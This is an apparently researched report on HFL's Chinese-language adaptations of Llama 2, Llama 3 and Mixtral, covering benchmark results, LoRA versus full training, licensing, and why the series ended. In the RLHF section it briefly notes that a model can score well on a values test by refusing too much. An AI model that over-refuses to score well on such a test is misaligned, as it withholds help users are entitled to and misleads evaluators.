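GSM8K is a set of English word problems at primary-school level. The model writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final number. HFL's scores for its models and for Mixtral come from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. The other scores come from Yang and colleagues (Llama 2) and Renmin University (Llama 3).

| Family | Original base model | After Chinese text | After instructions |
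|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 28.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 |
| Mixtral | 57.6 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 0.8 | – |

Cui and Yao attributed Chinese-Mixtral's score of zero to the format of its answers. The scoring program extracts the number after four hash signs, which the model never wrote, so the program recorded every answer as empty. The score recovered to 55.7 after instruction tuning, which supports this explanation and resembles the model's recovery on LongBench.

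Llama-3-Chinese-8B is harder to judge, because HFL reports 37.98 on GSM8K for the same model that scored 0.8 at Renmin University. A difference that large must come mostly from the prompt or from the way each test extracts answers. Renmin University's other results show a pattern:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama-3-Chinese-8B | Llama-3-SynE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 49.4 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| MMLU | 66.6 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
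| SAT-Math (multiple choice) | 38.6 | 36.8 | 43.6 |
| GSM8K | 54.4 | 0.8 | 60.8 |
| MAWPS (simple arithmetic problems) | 89.3 | 0.6 | 94.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.6 | 9.8 | 42.1 |

HFL's model maintained its performance on multiple-choice questions, but its scores fell to near zero when it had to write out a solution. A model that had lost the ability to add would not get 38% of GSM8K right in HFL's test, so the near-zero scores are mostly due to format.

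Format cannot easily explain the drop on HumanEval, though, where Llama 3 solved 60 of the 164 problems and HFL's version only 16. This test gives the model the beginning of a Python function and a description of what it should do, then runs the completed function to check its output, so there is no answer marker to omit. Some programs may have failed because the model kept writing after the function should have ended, but much of the drop probably reflects weaker programming. Chen and colleagues also saw coding performance fall sharply in their own early experiments with Llama 3, and added synthetic programming exercises to counter this.

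The missing marker was also a real loss. According to the model card for RUC-AIBOX's *Llama-3-SynE*, Renmin University's GSM8K prompt contained eight worked examples, so the model was shown the required pattern but did not copy it. A developer who relies on a base model to imitate examples would notice that failure, even if the model's arithmetic was intact.

### Was LoRA or the data the limit?

The last column of the table above shows Renmin University's own model, Llama-3-SynE. It started from the same Llama 3 8B as HFL's model and gained nearly nine points on C-Eval without getting worse at maths or programming, so HFL's weaker results were not due to the base model.

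Chen and colleagues trained on about 100 billion tokens, most of them English. In the main stage of 92.5 billion tokens, the ratio of Chinese to English was 2 to 8. The last 7.5 billion tokens were one part Chinese, seven parts English and two parts synthetic questions and answers on science and programming. In total, they used roughly 19 billion tokens of Chinese, less than the 30 billion or so in HFL's 120GB. More Chinese text alone would probably not have closed the gap.

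They also chose and ordered their text more carefully. A classifier sorted web pages by topic, and the team adjusted each topic's share according to how well the model was learning it. Chinese training started with passages the model could predict easily, which reduced the damage to its English in early experiments. Some of the exam gain may be narrower than it looks because the team based its topic list on the subjects of MMLU and CMMLU, but that would not explain the improvement in programming.

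Llama-3-SynE also differs from HFL's model in its training method, as its published settings do not include LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full training in continued pre-training. They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of program code, using full training and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Full training reached 26.3% on HumanEval. The best LoRA model, at rank 256, reached 22.4%, about what full training had achieved with 4 billion tokens. The gap was wider in maths, where full training reached 29.3% on GSM8K and LoRA reached 20.3%.

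However, LoRA preserved more of the model's existing knowledge. After the full run on code, the LoRA model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 54.5% for the fully trained model. Biderman and colleagues found that the changes made by full training had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. HFL's rank of 64 for Mixtral was within the usual range, so the model probably learned less from its Chinese text than it would have with full training. The comparison isn't exact, because HFL trained the embeddings and output layer in full.

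Later work complicates the second half of that finding. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the learning rate that was best for learning. In its experiments, full training also forgot less at a lower rate, and there was always a fully trained version that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) traced LoRA's forgetting to a few strong new directions that LoRA adds to the weight matrices and full training does not. These build up when a developer applies LoRA several times in a row, and such models tend to perform worse. HFL applied LoRA twice to most of its instruction models, but nobody has looked for this effect in them.

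The experiment closest to HFL's situation points to the data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* compares several ways of training Llama 2 7B on Basque:

| Training | Basque tasks | Learning from examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Full, Basque only | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| LoRA, Basque only | 28.0 | 39.6 |
| Full, Basque and English | 34.1 | 43.4 |

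With Basque alone, full training beat LoRA by less than a point on practical tasks and did far more damage to the model's ability to learn from examples. Adding English gained another five points and undid nearly all the damage. Cutting the learning rate tenfold instead of adding English raised the score for learning from examples only to 29.4, still well below LoRA's, and the model learned Basque less well.

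Zhao and colleagues also saw a need to include English text in the training data. After they trained the first LLaMA on half a billion tokens of Chinese, its perplexity on English text rose from 14.7 to 198.8. Open Chinese LLaMA, another adaptation, was trained on 100 billion tokens, including some English and code, and its English perplexity was 15.0.

HFL's main problem therefore seems to be its choice and mixture of text, with LoRA a smaller one. LoRA may have limited the harm from Chinese-only training, which would help explain why Chinese-Mixtral lost only 1.9 points on MMLU. No one has published results from training Llama 3 in full on HFL's 120GB of text, or with LoRA on Renmin University's mixture, either of which would test this directly.

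### Human preferences and the chatbot arena

HFL used RLHF to bring Chinese-Alpaca-2 closer to human preferences, which exams don't measure. In RLHF, developers usually train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with that model.

On HFL's own test of values, the 7B model's score rose from 88.3% to 97.5%, so the share of unacceptable answers fell by almost four fifths. Its C-Eval score hardly changed, so it apparently lost no knowledge. But HFL chose both the questions and the training, and a model can score well on this kind of test by refusing too much. The result shows that the model moved towards HFL's standards, but it is weak evidence of whether the model became more useful.

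HFL's public arena offers some outside opinion. It held 360 requests on subjects from maths to ethics, with three stored answers from each model. Visitors saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one or declared a tie. HFL published the share of votes each model won, leaving out ties, along with an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. Under Elo, the expected score of model A against model B is

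$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. These were some of the results on 27 February 2024:

| Model | Votes won | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct | 57.4% | 1571 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B-RLHF | 56.5% | 1474 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | 56.2% | 1451 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B-16K | 52.3% | 1563 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B | 48.7% | 1497 |

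Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct had the highest Elo rating and won the largest share of its votes, but the two measures rank some of the other models differently. The RLHF model won a larger share of its votes than the ordinary 7B model but had a lower rating. The ratings also imply that the 7B model with a 16K context should beat the 13B model about 66% of the time, although the 13B model won a larger share of its votes. A model's share of votes depends on which opponents it faced, and Elo ratings can change a lot with the most recent votes, so neither ranking is reliable for models this close together.

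All ten models in the arena were HFL's, so visitors could not compare Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct with Mistral AI's instruction model. The votes therefore cannot show whether HFL's training improved Mixtral's Chinese answers.

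## Licences, competition from native Chinese models and the end of the series

Developers choosing a Chinese-language model also had to consider what each licence allowed and how HFL's models compared with native Chinese models, which Chinese companies had trained from scratch.

### Meta's conditions

Meta did not allow commercial use of the first LLaMA, so HFL's first Chinese models were for research only. HFL confirms in its *FAQ* that companies may use the later Llama 2 family commercially, but tells them to read Meta's conditions first and says they are responsible for complying with them.

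Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gives users a free, worldwide right to use, change and distribute the model, and developers own their modifications. Anyone who distributes Llama 2 or a model derived from it must include a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. Meta's conditions therefore also apply to people who download HFL's versions.

Llama 2's licence requires a company to get Meta's separate permission, which it may refuse, if products from the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Fortune (2023) described this condition as a move to lock out rivals and pointed out that the month was June 2023. A company that passed 700 million users later would not need permission under this wording. Tencent would need it because its messaging service WeChat already had more than a billion users.

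A restriction on training other models affects many more people. Users may not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and models derived from it. A developer may therefore have Chinese-Alpaca-2 write example answers and train Chinese-LLaMA-2 on them, but may not train an Alibaba model on the same answers. Read literally, the rule also forbids training Llama 3 on them, since it is a separate model under a separate licence.

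Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits military uses, operating critical infrastructure and passing off the model's output as human work. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

For Llama 3, Meta kept these conditions and added two more. Distributors must display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3", and the name of any model they build from it must start with "Llama 3". The naming rule probably explains why HFL switched from Chinese-LLaMA-2 to Llama-3-Chinese. Meta's model card lists use in languages other than English as outside the model's intended scope, but allows developers such as HFL to adapt it to other languages if they follow the licence.

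Meta relaxed the restriction on output three months later. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that the licence for Llama 3.1 no longer prohibits using the model's output to improve other models, but developers who distribute a model trained on such output must start its name with "Llama". The change did not help users of HFL's models, which all came from earlier versions.

Mistral AI released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with far fewer conditions than the Llama licences. Distributors must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they change.

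| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes, with the 700-million-user limit | Yes, with the 700-million-user limit | Yes |
| Training other language models on its output | Only Llama 2 and its derivatives | Only Llama 3 and its derivatives | No restriction |
| Required name for derived models | None | Starts with "Llama 3" | None |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | No |

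### The Apache label and the ChatGPT data

HFL also labels Llama-3-Chinese-8B as Apache 2.0 on its model card. The label is misleading for a complete model. HFL can choose the terms for its own code and modifications, but it can't change the licence on Meta's weights, and training has combined its modifications with those weights. A company that relied on the label alone could miss Meta's user limit and restriction on output. Chinese-Mixtral doesn't have this problem, because the original model was already under Apache 2.0.

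HFL's instruction data includes answers that the *FAQ* describes as "crawled from ChatGPT". OpenAI's terms of use in 2023 prohibited customers from using output to develop models that compete with its own, and a general Chinese chatbot could well fall under that rule. However, the terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, so any breach would mainly concern whoever collected the answers. Downloading the finished model does not mean accepting OpenAI's terms.

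The practice continued after Llama 2. HFL's Hugging Face page lists a dataset called "ruozhiba_gpt4", which has about 4,900 examples. Ruozhiba is a Chinese forum known for absurd questions, and the name suggests that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answers.

### Scores of native Chinese models

While HFL was working on its Llama 2 family, Chinese companies published several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and two from start-ups, Baichuan's Baichuan 2 and 01.AI's Yi. The table compares the 5-shot scores of their base models with those of HFL's base models from about the same time. The native models' scores come from their developers, including Yang and colleagues for Baichuan 2 and Alibaba for Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 (*Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024).

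| Native model | Date | C-Eval | CMMLU | HFL model | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 7B | September 2023 | 54.0 | 57.1 | Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | September 2023 | 58.1 | 62.0 | Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-7B (updated version) | September 2023 | 63.5 | 62.2 | Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Yi-6B | November 2023 | 72.0 | 75.5 | Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 34.2 | 34.1 |
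| Qwen1.5-7B | February 2024 | 74.1 | 73.1 | Chinese-Mixtral | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | June 2024 | 83.2 | 83.9 | Llama-3-Chinese-8B | 49.0 | 51.2 |

The native models led by at least 16 points in every row. Qwen1.5-7B beat Chinese-Mixtral by 25 points on C-Eval, although Mixtral uses nearly twice as many parameters per token and needs several times as many in memory.

The developers used their own prompts and may not have used the same C-Eval questions, so small differences between native models are unreliable. These differences in testing can't explain the native models' lead over HFL's, however. Alibaba's results for the original Llama 3 8B were close to those of other laboratories. It scored 49.5 on C-Eval in Alibaba's test and 49.4 in HFL's, and 50.8 on CMMLU in Alibaba's test and 51.0 in Renmin University's.

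The amount of training data is a more likely explanation. Baichuan trained its models on 2.6 trillion tokens, including a large amount of Chinese. HFL's larger collection held about 30 billion, just over 1% of that. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and HFL's Chinese text added about 0.2% to that total.

### Exam questions in training data

A model can also do well on an exam because its training data contained the questions. Chinese developers argued openly about this in 2023. In *Skywork*, a report on another native model, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for such leaks. They measured how well each model predicted the official GSM8K maths questions and similar new ones written by GPT-4. If a model predicts the official questions much better, it was probably trained on them. Wei and colleagues concluded that test data contamination was a pressing problem.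 Their test used English maths problems, so it doesn't show how much C-Eval or CMMLU scores were inflated.

C-Eval's organisers keep the answers to its test questions private, which gives some protection against training on the test. But the questions are public, so a developer could have a stronger model answer them and train on the results. CMMLU's questions and answers are both public.

A simple calculation shows how large a leak would have to be to explain the native models' lead. Suppose a model can answer a share $s$ of the questions through its own knowledge and has memorised the answers to a random share $c$. Its expected score is then

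$$s_{\text{observed}} = s + c(1-s)$$

If Qwen2-7B were no more accurate than Llama-3-Chinese-8B on questions it had not memorised, $s$ would be 0.49, and it would need to have memorised about 67% of the C-Eval answers to score 0.832. Baichuan 2 7B would need to have memorised about 30% to get from HFL's 34.2 to 54.0. Leaks on that scale are possible but would have to affect several companies at once. More plausibly, leaks or practice on similar exam questions account for part of the lead, and better knowledge of Chinese subjects accounts for the rest.

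The two exams were also becoming less useful for comparing the best models, which could answer most of the questions. Alibaba's largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 91.0 on C-Eval and 90.1 on CMMLU in June 2024.

### Activity after May 2024

HFL had adapted Llama 2 and Llama 3 within weeks of their release. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, but HFL does not appear to have made a Chinese version of it or of any later Llama model. Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct-v3, from 30 May 2024, seems to have been the last in the series.

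HFL's code repositories have been almost inactive since then. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded one commit, or saved change, in the Llama 2 repository in the year to October 2026. Ecosyste.ms also recorded one in the Llama 3 repository in the year to June 2026. Yiming Cui, who leads both projects on GitHub, last updated them on 19 April 2026.

Those updates were probably minor, and Cui may have made the same small edit to each repository. Ecosyste.ms lists updates to the first-generation, Llama 2 and Llama 3 repositories within 70 seconds of one another. Good First Issue's *ymcui repositories* gives the same date for the latest commits to Chinese-Mixtral and four older projects, including the Chinese versions of ELECTRA and XLNet, two text-analysis models. RepoPilot's *ymcui/Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca* (2026), an automatically generated summary, lists the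 first-generation repository's latest change as an update to its README, the project's introductory page.

The Llama 2 code still requires mid-2023 versions of its main software libraries, and users reported only one new issue in the year to October 2026. The repository still has about 7,100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow.

People or automated systems still download one of the models regularly. In June 2026, HFL's Hugging Face page showed these figures, which cover roughly the previous month:

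| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct-v3 | 8,190 |
| The same model in GGUF, a format for personal computers | 412 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits | 374 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B-64K | 105 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B-64K | 93 |

Instruct-v3 had about 20 times as many downloads as its GGUF version and far more than the two long-context Llama 2 models. These downloads show that some software still depends on a model more than two years old. They don't show how many people use it, because a single automated system can download a model many times.

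The Qwen model in the table comes from later work, in which HFL compressed versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba's model for images and text. HFL used GPTQ, a method that stores each weight in fewer bits with little loss of accuracy. At 4 bits instead of the usual 16, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 3.5 GB instead of 14 GB. Alibaba had already trained the model in Chinese, so HFL did not need to.

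### Possible reasons for the end of the series

Neither HFL nor Cui appears to have publicly explained why the series stopped, so any proposed reason is an inference from the timing and HFL's other work.

Competition from native Chinese models is the most obvious explanation for the end of the series. HFL's method was attractive because Meta had already done the expensive initial pre-training, which Meta reports took 1.3 million hours of processor time for Llama 3 8B. But developers who start from Qwen also skip that step, and they get a model that already works well in Chinese. About a week after HFL released Instruct-v3, Alibaba published Qwen2-7B under Apache 2.0. It scored more than 30 points higher than HFL's models on C-Eval and was free of Meta's restrictions. HFL's later choice of Qwen2.5-VL also fits this explanation.

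Native Chinese models had been well ahead on exams since 2023, but that lead did not stop HFL from adapting Mixtral and Llama 3. In November 2023, the month 01.AI released Yi, Cui created the repository that later became the Llama 3 project. HFL evidently still saw some value in adapting Western models then, perhaps for research or for users who wanted Mixtral's design.

Diminishing gains from the method fit the timing better, since training on Chinese text had raised Llama 2's exam scores but not Mixtral's or Llama 3's. HFL could have improved its recipe, but even Renmin University's stronger version of Llama 3 scored 25 points below Qwen2-7B on C-Eval. Much larger models were not an easy alternative either, as HFL had already ruled out a 70B version of Llama 2 because of the cost and the expected benefit.

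The Llama 3 project was already a smaller effort. Its repository has 44 commits, 36 of them by Cui, compared with 201 commits by eight people in the Llama 2 repository. This is partly because HFL could reuse much of its earlier code, but fewer people also seem to have been working on the series even before Qwen2 appeared.

iFLYTEK's own commercial model, Spark, might have drawn staff and processors away from HFL. Liao (2023), in *iFlytek's Chair Pares Stake; Chinese AI Firm Releases Latest Large Language Model*, reports that the company released an upgraded Spark on 15 August 2023. That was one day after HFL published its 13B Llama 2 models. The two efforts then ran side by side for another nine months, so Spark alone is a weak explanation unless iFLYTEK changed its priorities in 2024, and there is no public evidence that it did.

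HFL's researchers moved to other subjects. Cui's work in 2025 included generating code from charts and testing models on chemistry olympiad problems with images. HFL also published ChartHal, a test of whether models invent details when they read scientific charts. This change may have been as much a result of the series ending as a cause of it. The series most likely ended because HFL's method had stopped producing clear gains on newer Western models and because native Chinese models gave its researchers a better starting point for new work.
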